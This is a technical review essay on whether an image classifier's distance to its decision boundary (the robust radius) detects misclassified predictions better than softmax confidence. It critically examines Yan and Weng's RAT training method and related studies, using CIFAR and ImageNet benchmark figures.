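The features of these networks therefore still contained information about the radius that the logit margin had lost. The correlations remained below those of the other 30 networks, so the pseudo-margin recovered only part of the order. The pseudo-margin also has to learn from attack results. At the speed FAB reached in Yan and Weng's test, attacking 5,000 images would take about five minutes, which is short for a one-time step. Afterwards, each prediction needs only the usual forward pass and a few small layers.

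In principle the same approach could provide a fast radius score for detecting errors, without the gradient that RR-Fast requires. However, a user with labelled images can instead train a network to predict errors directly, using the design that Corbière and colleagues built to estimate the confidence of predictions. Ngnawé and colleagues adapted their own network from that design. The pseudo-margin is trained on radii, which can be computed without labels, so it would be most useful where images are plentiful and labels are scarce.

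Zhang and colleagues later used the logit margin to detect images that an attacker has altered. They reason that an attacker limited to small perturbations can push an image only slightly past the boundary, which leaves it with a small margin. Consistent with this, 99% of the adversarial images that Ngnawé and colleagues generated with FAB on each network had logit margins below the threshold for vulnerable predictions. Small margins are expected from FAB, however, because it looks for the nearest point past the boundary, and an attacker who accepts a larger perturbation can obtain a larger margin. For an ordinary misclassified photograph, no perturbation limit restricts its distance from the boundary.

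## Observed radii of correct and wrong predictions

Several research groups have measured distances to the decision boundary in trained image classifiers, and all of them found more errors among predictions near the boundary. But the radii of correct and wrong predictions overlap considerably, and these comparisons mostly do not show whether softmax confidence would have separated the two groups just as well.

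*Interpreting Neural Networks Using Flip Points* (Yousefzadeh and O'Leary, 2019) proposed distance to the boundary as a measure of confidence and compared it with softmax scores. This was six years before Yan and Weng wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had explored the robust radius for detecting misclassifications. Yan and Weng contributed tests with standard measures such as AUROC and AURC, faster estimates, and a training method.

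### Flip points on handwritten digits

Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained two networks on MNIST digits, each with 12 hidden layers and each on a different half of the 60,000 training images. They converted each image's 784 pixel values into Haar wavelet coefficients, which record differences in brightness between neighbouring areas at several scales, and used the 100 most significant as inputs. Each network classified its own half perfectly and about 97.6% of the other half correctly, so together they made about 1,450 mistakes.

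For every image, Yousefzadeh and O'Leary looked for the closest flip point between the predicted class and each of the nine others. They minimised the L2 distance from the image to a point where the two classes are tied and ahead of the rest. The smallest of the nine distances is the robust radius, measured here in wavelet coefficients. If a standard solver failed, they used their homotopy method. It first changes the last layer's biases so that the image becomes a flip point, and rescales the activation functions to keep the gradients usable. It then restores the original network in up to ten steps, starting each search from the previous solution. Finding a closest flip point took less than a second on a 2017 laptop.

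The mistakes almost always lay close to the boundary, but more than 73% of them had a softmax score of at least 80%. Softmax scores ranged from 31% to 100% for mistakes and from 37% to 100% for correct predictions. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary conclude that softmax cannot identify mistakes, but this doesn't follow, because a range depends only on the two most extreme images, and overconfident scores can still rank predictions well.

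Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also argue that if softmax were a good proxy for distance, plotting one against the other would give a nearly straight line. But softmax scores flatten out far from the boundary, so the plot would curve even if softmax ranked images exactly as distance does. They give no AUROC for either score. Their results therefore link small distances to errors but don't show that distance detects errors better than softmax.

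The gap between correct and wrong predictions may also be somewhat exaggerated. The comparison covered the whole training set, so the correct predictions seem to include images the network had trained on, and training may have pushed the boundary away from them. A smaller experiment suggests that this matters little. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary trained a network to classify breast masses as benign or malignant from 30 features of digitised images. Its correct predictions had an average distance of 0.106 on the training set and 0.103 on the test set, while its mistakes on the test set averaged 0.022. All the mistakes had softmax scores of at least 97.4%. However, the test set had only about 114 cases, so at 94.7% accuracy the average for mistakes is based on only six.

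A small distance to the boundary is weak evidence of an error on its own. For one of the two MNIST networks, 9,463 training images lay within 0.75 of the boundary, but the network made only about 714 mistakes on the entire training set, so at least 92% of those images were classified correctly. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary selected these images to show that images near the boundary are especially useful for training, and a threshold for detecting errors would have to be lower than 0.75.

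Yousefzadeh and O'Leary also checked which class lay on the other side of the nearest boundary. For misclassified images close to a boundary, the true class was always the nearest or tied for nearest. One network classified an 8 as a 3 with a softmax score of 98%. The distance to the boundary with 8 was 0.16, compared with 0.56 for the next closest class, 5, and 2.16 for the farthest, 4. This fits the geometric argument that a misclassified image tends to lie just outside the region of its true class. A system could therefore report "3, but possibly 8". The class with the second-highest softmax score might also have been 8, but they don't make that comparison.

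### Images closer to the boundary than their confidence suggests

Bennette, Maurer and Sisti (2020), in *Harnessing Adversarial Distances to Discover High-Confidence Errors*, took softmax confidence into account. They used the Boundary Attack, which needs only the predicted labels. The attack starts from a heavily altered image that already has a different label and moves along the boundary towards the original. They measured distance as the average change per pixel and fitted a smooth curve relating it to confidence. Their score is an image's distance minus the curve's value at that image's confidence. A low score means that the image is closer to the boundary than others with similar confidence.

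They tested the score on three two-class tasks, each set up to produce confident errors. In the first, which classified cats and dogs, they removed black cats from the training images so that the network would associate light fur with cats. In the second, they trained on colour photographs of faces and tested on grey ones. In the third, they overtrained a footwear classifier. They applied temperature scaling to all three networks so that ordinary overconfidence would be less likely to explain the results.

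In each run, Bennette and colleagues took 2,000 predictions with confidence above 65% and checked the labels of those with the lowest scores. On cats and dogs, the first 20 contained about four times as many errors as their confidence implied, and the first 50 contained more than twice as many. Random sampling and three other search methods found about as many errors as expected. Distance therefore provided some information about errors that confidence lacked, at least for the lowest-scoring 1% of images in a task with a built-in bias.

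However, checking the least confident predictions found more errors in total, as expected, since a prediction with 66% confidence should be wrong about a third of the time. The experiment doesn't show how well the plain radius would have done, because the score leaves out the part of the distance that confidence predicts. *Generalized Adversarial Distances to Efficiently Discover Classifier Errors* (2021) extends the method to data other than images and again reports more errors among confident predictions than the classifier's confidence implied.

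### Accuracy in ten groups ordered by distance

*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) provides the broadest comparison across datasets. Qin and colleagues trained a ResNet-29 on CIFAR-10 (91.4% accuracy), a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-100 (79.2%) and a ResNet-101 on ImageNet (77.7%). They used the Carlini–Wagner attack to estimate each test image's L2 radius, the distance to any change in the predicted class, so the radii did not depend on the true labels. They then sorted the images by radius into ten groups of equal size.

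Accuracy rose with distance on all three datasets. The attack's binary search for the constant c had only three steps, so some distances may be well above the exact radius. Random errors of this kind would put some images in the wrong groups and weaken the measured trend, so the true trend may be stronger.

Average confidence also rose with distance, but it exceeded accuracy in every group. The difference was generally largest among images with small radii, and the expected calibration error was close to zero among images with the largest radii. On ImageNet, however, the group closest to the boundary was relatively well calibrated. Qin and colleagues suggest that the larger training set may have reduced overfitting. This exception matters little for finding errors because it concerns calibration.

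It is tempting to conclude that the radius corrects softmax where softmax is most overconfident. But the same pattern could appear even if the radius added nothing. Suppose that predictions with 99% confidence are right 98% of the time and those with 80% confidence are right 60% of the time, whatever their radius:

| Group | Share with 80% confidence | Average confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
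|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small radii | 60% | 87.6% | 75.2% | 12.4 points |
| Large radii | 5% | 98.1% | 96.1% | 2.0 points |

The group with small radii may be far more overconfident only because it contains more predictions with 80% confidence. Ruling this out requires comparing images with the same confidence but different radii, as Bennette and colleagues did approximately.

Qin and colleagues also trained each network five times from different random starting points and measured how much the predicted probabilities varied between runs. The variance was much higher for images with small radii, plausibly because the boundary shifts slightly from run to run, which changes the probabilities most for images near it.

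### Distributions on newer architectures

Yan and Weng plotted the L∞ radii of correct and wrong predictions for three networks. They tested two convolutional networks, a WideResNet and a DenseNet, on CIFAR-10, and a vision transformer (ViT), which processes an image as a sequence of patches, on ImageNet. Wrong predictions generally had smaller radii on all three, so the association is not limited to small images or convolutional networks.

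On their normally trained ResNet-18, Yan and Weng found a median radius 5.3 times as large for correct predictions (0.000891) as for wrong ones (0.000167). But a difference between medians is weak evidence of how well the radius detects misclassified images. It guarantees only that the smaller half of the radii for wrong predictions lie below the larger half of those for correct predictions. These two halves account for a quarter of all pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction, so the AUROC could in principle be anywhere from 0.25 to 1.

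The AUROC on this network was 0.83, so a random wrong prediction has a larger radius than a random correct one about 17% of the time. If the logarithms of the radii were normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the medians and the AUROC would imply that individual radii typically differ from their group's median by a factor of about 3.5. About 9% of correct predictions would then have a radius below the median for wrong ones, 0.000167. If 5% of all predictions were wrong, flagging every radius below that median would catch half of the errors, but only about 23% of the flagged predictions would be wrong.

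### When every image is close to a boundary

A perturbation of size 8/255 can change nearly every prediction of a network with no defence against attacks. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) describes this size as the most common for CIFAR. If an invisible change can alter nearly any label, one might object that a radius of 0.0009 is no more meaningful than one of 0.0002.

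That is a fair objection if the concern is an attacker, who can easily manage either perturbation, but error detection depends on the order of the radii, not their scale.

The measurements support this reply. The attack by Qin and colleagues succeeded on every image in all three datasets, yet groups of images with larger radii still had higher accuracy. Radii can also differ greatly within one network. Yousefzadeh and O'Leary give examples of images at distances of 0.178 and 2.14 from the boundary of their network for ships and planes, a factor of 12. The ranking of images by radius can also stay largely the same when the radii grow. When Yan and Weng retrained the ResNet-18 adversarially, the median radii of correct and wrong predictions both rose about three- to fourfold, but the median for correct predictions was still about seven times the other.

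A more serious worry is that the attacks could create part of the association. An attack whose gradients vanish, as PGD's did in Croce and Hein's test, overestimates the radii of confident predictions, and confident predictions are more often correct. This probably doesn't explain the results of Qin and colleagues, because the Carlini–Wagner attack, like FAB, uses logit gaps instead of the cross-entropy loss. Yan and Weng's estimates use only the sign of each entry in the cross-entropy gradient, so a small gradient doesn't affect them unless it rounds to zero.

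### Possible causes of the association

None of these comparisons explains why errors tend to have small radii. A slightly misplaced boundary could produce errors beside it, as in the geometric argument. Some images may also be ambiguous, which would put them near the boundary and make errors likely. In that case, moving the boundary farther away would enlarge their radii without making the predictions more reliable.

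Bennette and colleagues suggest that misclassified images with small distances often contain contradictory evidence, so a small change is enough to switch the prediction. In one example, their network classified a picture of a dog as a cat. LIME, a method that estimates which parts of an image matter most to a prediction, highlighted a light-coloured hand. After a small perturbation the network returned "dog", and LIME highlighted the dog's dark nose. The explanation is plausible for the cat and dog errors, given the bias in the training images, but a few selected pictures can't show how common the mechanism is.

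If small radii and errors only share a cause, enlarging the radii may not prevent errors or make them easier to detect. Testing this requires experiments that change the radii through training and measure the effect on errors.

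## Experiments that change how the model is trained

Yan and Weng trained networks in ways meant to enlarge or shrink the robust radii, then measured how well the radius detected errors. On a ResNet-18, the radii grew or shrank about three- to fourfold, but detection barely changed. On a WideResNet, detection improved under every altered training method, including the one meant to shrink the radii.

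### Three training objectives

Ordinary training adjusts the network's weights Θ to lower the cross-entropy loss CE(x, y) on each training image x with true label y. Adversarial training lowers the loss at the worst point in a small ball around the image:

min over Θ of [ max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x′, y) ]

The budget ε is the size of the ball. If the boundary passes through the ball, the loss at the worst point is high even when the network classifies x correctly, so training tends to move the boundary away from x.

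The reversed objective replaces the inner maximum with a minimum:

min over Θ of [ min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x′, y) ]

The network now trains on the easiest version of each image. This training does little to push the boundary away from the images, because even an image right beside the boundary has an easy version farther inside the correct region.

RAT adds one of these two terms to the ordinary loss, depending on whether the network currently classifies the training image correctly:

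- If ŷ(x) = y, the loss is CE(x, y) + max over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x′, y).
- If ŷ(x) ≠ y, the loss is CE(x, y) + min over ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ ε of CE(x′, y).

Yan and Weng approximate each inner problem with one FGSM step. The maximization uses x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ CE(x, y)), and the minimization subtracts the ε term instead of adding it. The step can use the true label y because it is available during training.

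An earlier paper, *MMA Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), also treats correctly classified and misclassified training images differently. For each correctly classified image, it estimates the distance to the decision boundary and pushes the boundary away until that distance reaches a set limit. Misclassified images get only the ordinary loss. The method is meant to resist attacks, and the paper does not test whether it makes errors easier to detect.

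### How a wrong image can stay near the boundary

Suppose a network has two classes, cat and dog, and the logit gap between them changes by 2 when an image moves 0.001 in the worst direction. A picture of a cat lies 0.0006 on the dog side of the boundary, so the network gets it wrong. The reversed objective treats it as follows:

1. The FGSM step moves the picture by 0.001 in the direction that lowers the loss, towards the cat region.
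2. The moved picture lies 0.0004 inside the cat region, where the network classifies it correctly.
3. The loss there is 0.37, compared with 1.46 for the original picture.
4. The weights respond to the loss at the moved picture, so the update does little to correct the original.

How strongly an update pushes the logit gap towards the true class depends on the probability that the network gives the wrong class at the point where it computes the loss. For three pictures of cats, these probabilities are:

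| Picture | Ordinary loss | Adversarial term | Reversed term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, 0.0006 from the boundary | 0.23 | 0.69 | 0.04 |
| Wrong, 0.0006 from the boundary | 0.77 | 0.96 | 0.31 |
| Wrong, 0.004 from the boundary | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The reversed term is therefore weak only for errors close to the boundary. It acts at nearly full strength on the picture 0.004 away, which moves the boundary closer to that picture and shrinks its radius.

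However, the ordinary loss pushes in the same direction, and RAT keeps it for every image. The misclassified image near the boundary gets a total push of 0.77 + 0.31 = 1.08, which is more than ordinary training alone would give it but less than the 1.73 it would get with the adversarial term. RAT corrects errors near the boundary less forcefully than adversarial training does, but it never pushes towards the wrong class. Yan and Weng write on their project page that misclassified points are "allowed to remain near" the boundary, which describes the mechanism better than the paper's statement that RAT pulls them closer.

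The push also changes abruptly when an image crosses the boundary. The total is about 0.69 when the image is 0.0001 on the wrong side, and it rises to about 1.31 at 0.0001 on the right side, where the adversarial term replaces the reversed one. An image that has just become correctly classified therefore gets a strong push away from the boundary, which should help to separate correctly classified images from misclassified ones. But RAT applies this push only to training images. RAT has no way to identify in advance which new images the network will misclassify, so the separation has to carry over to them.

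### Budget, Mixup and schedules

Yan and Weng set ε to 0.001 on every dataset. This is about a thirtieth of the usual 8/255.

Yan and Weng also used Mixup, which trains the model on blends of two images, xᵢ and xⱼ. Each blend is λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, and its label combines the two original labels in the same proportions. Mixup draws λ at random from a Beta(α, α) distribution. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they set α to 1, which makes every λ between 0 and 1 equally likely. On ImageNet, they set it to 0.2, so most blends closely resemble one of the two originals.

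| Dataset | Starting point | Epochs | Batch size | Initial learning rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random weights | 500 | 128 | 0.2 |
| CIFAR-100 | Random weights | 360 | 256 | 0.1 |
| ImageNet | Pretrained weights | 80 | 1,024 | 0.5 |

The learning rate, which controls the size of each update, followed a cosine schedule with five warm-up epochs (passes through the training set).

### Larger radii without better detection

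Yan and Weng trained the ResNet-18 in three ways and compared the median radii, given here in units of 0.0001:

| Training | Correct predictions | Wrong predictions | Ratio | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 8.91 | 1.67 | 5.3 | 0.8293 |
| Adversarial | 33.38 | 4.91 | 6.8 | 0.8249 |
| Reversed | 2.49 | 0.45 | 5.5 | 0.8246 |

Both training methods changed the radii as intended, but AUROC stayed near 0.83. Yan and Weng attribute this to the methods treating correct and incorrect predictions alike, so the radii of both groups shift together and the groups are no easier to tell apart.

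Adversarial training raised the ratio between the two groups' median radii from 5.3 to 6.8, which alone should have raised AUROC a little. AUROC did not rise because the radii within each group also became more spread out. If the logarithms of the radii are normally distributed with equal spread in both groups, as in the earlier calculation for this network, the typical factor between a radius and its group's median rose from about 3.5 to 4.3.

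Ding and colleagues offer a reason why a fixed budget ε could have this effect. When an adversarial training update lowers the worst loss within ε of an image, it raises a lower bound on the image's distance to the decision boundary if that distance is greater than ε. If the distance is smaller, the update raises only an upper bound, and the distance may stay the same or shrink. Under standard training, the ResNet-18's median radius was below the budget of 0.001 even for correct predictions, so many images probably started with the boundary closer than ε.

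Ding and colleagues saw this result in a CIFAR-10 network that they trained adversarially with an L2 budget of 2.5. Of the 500 training images they tracked, some ended up more than 2.5 from the boundary, but 37.8% were still within 0.05 of it, compared with 20.4% under MMA training. Both percentages include misclassified images, whose distance they define as zero. If adversarial training moves easy images far from the boundary but leaves hard ones near it, the hard images that the network classifies correctly will still have radii similar to those of misclassified images. The median radius of correct predictions can then rise a lot without improving AUROC.

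Greater robustness does not reliably improve detection at larger budgets either. In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) compared several forms of adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255, using scores based on the network's outputs rather than the radius. In one set of runs, plain adversarial training had a robust accuracy of 52.1% and an AUROC of 0.858 on unaltered images. A version of TRADES that also perturbs the network's weights had a higher robust accuracy, 56.4%, but a lower AUROC, 0.799. Their accuracies on unaltered images differed by only one percentage point. The comparison has no ordinarily trained network, so it can't show whether adversarial training itself helps or harms detection.

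### The WideResNet results

The second experiment gave a different answer. Yan and Weng trained a WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10 with each objective and used RR-BS, their search along a single gradient direction, to estimate the radii:

| Training | AUROC | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.9261 ± 0.0053 | 4.08 ± 0.27 |
| Adversarial | 0.9548 ± 0.0069 | 1.88 ± 0.48 |
| Reversed | 0.9503 ± 0.0077 | 2.54 ± 0.61 |
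| RAT | 0.9585 ± 0.0034 | 1.60 ± 0.19 |

Yan and Weng conclude that RAT works better than either of the objectives it combines. RAT has the best averages, but plain adversarial training achieves 89% of its improvement over standard training in both AUROC and AURC. The remaining differences, 0.0037 in AUROC and 0.28 in AURC, are smaller than adversarial training's standard deviations of 0.0069 and 0.48. I would not conclude from these figures that treating wrong images separately helps, though it may.

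The reversed objective is supposed to do the opposite of adversarial training, yet it improved AUROC by 75% as much as RAT did. If larger radii caused better detection, the reversed objective should have made detection worse. It seems more likely that the altered training methods share some feature that helped, or that the standard network was unusually poor.

### What could reconcile the two experiments

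Mixup is one candidate for the shared ingredient. Yan and Weng list it among RAT's training settings but don't say whether they also used it for the networks trained with the standard, adversarial and reversed objectives. If only the standard network was trained without Mixup, part of the improvement could come from Mixup rather than from any of the three objectives.

Mixup could affect the radii directly. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising the Mixup loss approximately minimises an upper bound on the adversarial loss. A network trained with Mixup and the reversed objective might therefore have larger radii than one trained with the reversed objective alone. Yan and Weng do not report radii for the WideResNets, so it is unclear whether the reversed objective shrank their radii as it did on the ResNet-18.

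Mixup by itself does not consistently improve misclassification detection. With softmax confidence as the score, it raised AUROC from 0.898 to 0.934 on Yan and Weng's WideResNet but lowered it from 0.924 to 0.899 on their ResNet-110. In *OpenMix*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2023) found that Mixup lowered AUROC on all three CIFAR-10 networks they tested. Mixup could still explain the WideResNet result.

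A weak baseline could also be responsible. Zhu and colleagues describe "reliable overfitting", in which a network's confidence gets worse at separating errors from correct predictions late in training, while its test accuracy still improves. Yan and Weng's standard WideResNet was more accurate than the one in *OpenMix* (97.55% against 95.91%) but had a lower softmax AUROC (0.898 against 0.931), which would fit a network trained for too long. Any method that delays overfitting could then improve detection, whichever way it moves the boundary. This is only a guess, because the training recipes also differed in other ways.

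The reported standard deviations come from re-splitting the test images, not from retraining the network, so they would not reveal a poor baseline. All the WideResNet comparisons use the same baseline result, so if that network trained unusually badly, every alternative would look good. Sournac and colleagues did retrain their networks, using three random seeds. The standard deviation in AUROC was below 0.01 in most cases, but it was 0.0345 for one method, which is larger than RAT's improvement.

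The datasets may differ too. Yan and Weng don't name the dataset for the ResNet-18, and its AUROC of 0.83 is low for CIFAR-10 and closer to the 0.85 to 0.87 that softmax confidence reached on their CIFAR-100 networks. The same budget could well have a different effect on a dataset with more classes and more errors.

Some independent evidence suggests that adversarial training improves confidence scores. *Robust Models are less Over-Confident* (Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2022) compared 71 adversarially trained networks with ordinary networks of the same architecture. The adversarially trained networks were less confident in their wrong predictions, even on unaltered images, and their softmax confidence helped to identify errors. However, lower confidence in errors doesn't by itself guarantee a better ranking, and some of these networks had extra training data that their ordinary counterparts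 lacked. Any real benefit would also apply to softmax confidence, so it isn't a specific argument for measuring the radius.

### Running out of training errors

RAT differs from adversarial training only on images that the network misclassifies during training, and an accurate network misclassifies few. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images. At a training accuracy of 99.9%, the network misclassifies 50 of them, or about one image in every eight batches of 128. At 100%, the reversed term never applies, and RAT becomes adversarial training plus the ordinary loss. This could explain why the two methods performed so similarly on the WideResNet.

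Zhu and colleagues raise the same objection to methods that learn to recognise errors from misclassified training images. A network makes plenty of errors early in training, but it makes many of them when it has barely learned the task, and these may not resemble its final mistakes. This should be less of a problem on ImageNet, because networks usually still misclassify many of its training images at the end of training.

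Mixup may provide more errors, depending on how RAT treats the blends. Yan and Weng don't explain whether RAT counts it as an error when the network returns "truck" for a blend that is 55% cat and 45% truck. If RAT compares the prediction with the larger component, the network will often be wrong on blends near half and half. With α = 1, a fifth of all blends contain at least 40% of each image, so the reversed term would keep applying even if the network classified every original image correctly. With α = 0.2, only about 6% of blends are this evenly mixed.

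These errors are unusual, though, because a half-and-half blend is ambiguous by design and arguably belongs near the boundary, whereas a misclassified test image usually shows one object. RAT would train the network to keep ambiguous blends close to the boundary, but it's an open question whether real mistakes would end up there too. If RAT instead perturbs only unblended images, Mixup provides extra errors only to the extent that it stops the network from fitting those images perfectly.

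*A Survey on Mixup Augmentations and Beyond* (2024) describes cases in which networks trained with Mixup began to perform worse after many epochs. One proposed explanation is that blending adds noise to the labels, and the network starts to fit that noise late in training. RAT's 500 epochs on CIFAR-10 could be long enough for this to happen. Yan and Weng do not report the number of training errors in each epoch or repeat the experiment without Mixup, which would show how much the reversed term contributes.

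### Training on outliers with OpenMix

OpenMix makes up for the shortage of errors by using outliers, which are images that belong to none of the network's classes, to create uncertain examples.

An older method, Outlier Exposure, trains the network to spread its probability evenly over all classes on outlier images. This works well for recognising images of unfamiliar objects, but Zhu and colleagues found that it does not help to detect misclassified images of familiar ones. On a CIFAR-10 WideResNet, it left AUROC almost unchanged and raised FPR95 from 30% to 39%. The network also became less confident in its correct predictions, which made them harder to tell from errors. The features of each class became more tightly packed, which Zhu and colleagues argue removes information about which images are hard.

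OpenMix changes both the labels and the images. It adds a reject class to the K ordinary ones and blends each outlier x̃ with a training image x:

x̌ = λx + (1 − λ)x̃

The blend's label gives weight λ to the training image's true class and 1 − λ to the reject class, so a blend of 70% cat and 30% outlier is labeled "70% cat, 30% reject". The training loss is the ordinary cross-entropy on the original images plus γ times the cross-entropy on the blends.

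At prediction time, the network picks the most likely of the K ordinary classes and uses that class's softmax probability as the confidence score. When an image resembles a blend, some of the probability goes to the reject class, which lowers the score. Zhu and colleagues argue that the network is overconfident partly because ordinary training rarely shows it such in-between images.

The reject class and the blending are both necessary. On a CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, adding only the reject class left AURC × 1,000 almost unchanged, at 9.55 compared with 9.52 for ordinary training. Blending without a reject class, with the outlier's share of the label spread evenly over the ordinary classes, worsened it to 12.38. Using both lowered it to 6.31. Accuracy rose slightly, from 94.30% to 94.98%, which accounts for some of that improvement, but AUROC also rose, from 0.901 to 0.921.

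Yan and Weng object that OpenMix needs too much extra data. For CIFAR-10 it used 300,000 outlier images, six times as many as the training set has, while RAT uses none. The images need no labels, but someone has to check that none show any of the ordinary classes. The requirement may be less strict than it sounds, since OpenMix still helped noticeably when Zhu and colleagues replaced the photographs with random noise, although real images worked better.

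## Benchmarks against softmax confidence

Yan and Weng report that their method lowers AURC by up to 29.3% compared with earlier methods. Most of that reduction comes from training the network differently, and only a small part from replacing maximum softmax probability (MSP) with the robust radius. They compared the two scores on five RAT-trained networks. The radius was clearly better on one, close to MSP on three, and clearly worse on the fifth, an ImageNet network.

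### Datasets, splits and rival scores

Yan and Weng trained a ResNet-110 and a WideResNet-28 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. They set aside a random 20% of the labelled test images to choose each score's settings, and measured the scores on the remaining 80%. They repeated this with three random splits. For each CIFAR dataset, the 20% is 2,000 images. A network with 97.55% accuracy makes about 49 mistakes on them, which is not many for choosing between settings by AURC.

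All the softmax-based scores got the input pre-processing mentioned earlier. For a confidence score C and a step size ε, it replaces the image x with

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓ log C(x))

This step raises the confidence by different amounts on different images, so it can change their ranking. Yan and Weng tuned ε over 12 values between 0 and 0.001, so "MSP" in their results means MSP after this step unless they chose ε = 0.

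Besides MSP, the benchmark includes three rival scores. ODIN began as a method for recognising images unlike the training data. It is MSP with a tunable temperature T:

C(x) = maxₖ exp(fₖ(x)/T) / Σⱼ exp(fⱼ(x)/T)

With T = 1 it is the same as MSP, so any advantage must come from the temperature.

DOCTOR uses all the softmax probabilities through the Gini index, which is high when they are spread over many classes:

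G(x) = 1 − Σₖ pₖ(x)²

A low G means high confidence. Cattelan and Silva (2023) point out in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator* that DOCTOR's other variant is equivalent to maximum softmax probability (MSP).

RelU, short for relative uncertainty, learns from labelled examples which pairs of classes signal an error when they share the probability. Dadalto, Romanelli and colleagues (2023), in *A Data-Driven Measure of Relative Uncertainty for Misclassification Detection*, define it as

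U(x) = Σᵢ Σⱼ dᵢⱼ pᵢ(x) pⱼ(x)

RelU's weight dᵢⱼ is zero if i = j and otherwise proportional to max(0, λ × Wᵢⱼ − (1 − λ) × Rᵢⱼ), where Wᵢⱼ and Rᵢⱼ are the averages of pᵢpⱼ over wrong and right predictions. Suppose one image has probabilities of 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for dog, and another has 0.7 for cat and 0.3 for truck. MSP and DOCTOR give both images the same score. RelU gives the first a higher uncertainty if the model often split probability between cat and dog in past errors.

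RelU had the lowest AUROC of the four softmax-based scores on all five networks, often by a wide margin (0.8085 against 0.8980 for MSP on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet). Dadalto and colleagues, by contrast, found RelU best in 11 of 20 settings. They used FPR95 with the roles of errors and correct predictions reversed, as the share of errors accepted when the threshold accepts 95% of correct predictions. They found AUROC similar across methods.

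The amount of data may explain the difference. Yan and Weng estimated the weights from half of each tuning set. On CIFAR-10, that half has 1,000 images with about 25 errors, from which RelU has to learn weights for 45 pairs of classes. On CIFAR-100, it has about 180 errors for 4,950 pairs. Their results show that RelU works badly with this little data, and I would not conclude more from them.

### What the headline figures compare

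The abstract reports a 29.3% reduction in AURC and a 21.62% reduction in FPR95, both for the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110. These figures compare the radius on a RAT-trained network with MSP on a standard one. The AURC reduction is relative, with AURC × 1,000 falling from 5.09 to 3.60. The FPR95 reduction is in percentage points, from 38.21% to 16.59%, which is a relative reduction of 57%.

Yan and Weng report larger reductions in the main text for the CIFAR-10 WideResNet, this time against ODIN. FPR95 fell from 52.82% to 13.68%, and their "39.14% reduction" is again in percentage points. They also report a 45.98% reduction in AURC, which appears to be a slip. AURC fell from 3.48 to 1.60, which is a 54.0% reduction, and 45.98% is the share that remained.

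They also measured MSP on the RAT-trained networks, which makes it possible to separate the two changes. On the ResNet-110 behind the abstract's figures:

| Training | Score | AUROC | FPR95 | AURC × 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | MSP | 0.9238 | 38.21% | 5.09 |
| RAT | MSP | 0.9412 | 19.90% | 3.77 |
| RAT | Radius | 0.9480 | 16.59% | 3.60 |

RAT training accounts for 18.31 points of the 21.62-point reduction in FPR95 and for 89% of the reduction in AURC. AURC fell even though RAT slightly lowered the network's accuracy, from 96.40% to 95.68%, which on its own would raise AURC. RAT's recipe includes Mixup, so the RAT objective alone may not explain the training effect.

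For the WideResNet, the radius was also tested on the standard network, so we can add RAT training and replace MSP with the radius in either order. Together, the two changes lowered AURC × 1,000 from 4.43 to 1.60. Training accounts for 73% of that reduction if it comes first and 88% if it comes second. For AUROC, training's shares are 65% and 54%, so the choice of score accounts for more of the improvement in AUROC than in AURC.

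### The radius and MSP on RAT-trained networks

A fair test of the score keeps the network fixed. On the five RAT-trained networks, with RR-BS as the estimate of the radius, Yan and Weng found:

| Network | AUROC, radius | AUROC, MSP | FPR95, radius | FPR95, MSP | AURC × 1,000, radius | AURC × 1,000, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 WideResNet | 0.9585 | 0.9373 | 13.68% | 33.76% | 1.60 | 2.36 |
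| CIFAR-10 ResNet-110 | 0.9480 | 0.9412 | 16.59% | 19.90% | 3.60 | 3.77 |
| CIFAR-100 WideResNet | 0.8928 | 0.8935 | 34.30% | 36.11% | 39.10 | 41.11 |
| CIFAR-100 ResNet-110 | 0.8635 | 0.8693 | 43.75% | 44.72% | 67.73 | 69.23 |
| ImageNet ResNet-50 | 0.8465 | 0.8679 | 53.10% | 47.37% | 71.85 | 64.99 |

The radius has a substantial advantage only on the first network, where it lowers AURC by 32%. On the CIFAR-10 ResNet-110, the AURC difference of 0.17 is smaller than the standard deviation of either score (0.39 for the radius and 0.22 for MSP).

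On CIFAR-100, the radius and MSP tie on AUROC for the WideResNet, and MSP is slightly better for the ResNet-110, but the radius is better on FPR95 and AURC for both networks. These measures can give different results because FPR95 depends on the few errors with the highest scores, and AURC gives such errors extra weight. The radius seems to have left fewer errors among its most confident predictions but ordered the rest a little worse. Traub and colleagues proposed AUGRC as an alternative to AURC that reduces this extra weight. It depends only on AUROC and accuracy, so on a single network it always ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC. By their formula, AUGRC × 1,000 would be 31.7 for the radius and 31.6 for MSP on the WideResNet, and 52.5 and 51.4 on the ResNet-110.

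On ImageNet the radius is worse by all three measures, and this is the most precise of the five comparisons. If the test set was 80% of the usual 50,000 images, it contained about 9,000 errors. By a standard approximation, the sampling error in MSP's AUROC is then about 0.0025, much less than the difference of 0.0214. The CIFAR-10 WideResNet made only about 190 errors, so the sampling error is about 0.012. The difference of 0.0212 is probably still real, because both scores ranked the same images and their sampling errors should partly cancel.

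MSP on the standard ImageNet network also outperforms the radius, with an AUROC of 0.8644, an FPR95 of 45.95% and an AURC × 1,000 of 69.69. The AURC comparison understates the radius's disadvantage because the RAT-trained network was more accurate (77.29% against 76.20%). A perfect ranking would have an AURC × 1,000 of about 28.0 on the RAT-trained network and 30.9 on the standard one. The radius is 43.9 above its minimum, compared with 38.8 for MSP on the standard network.

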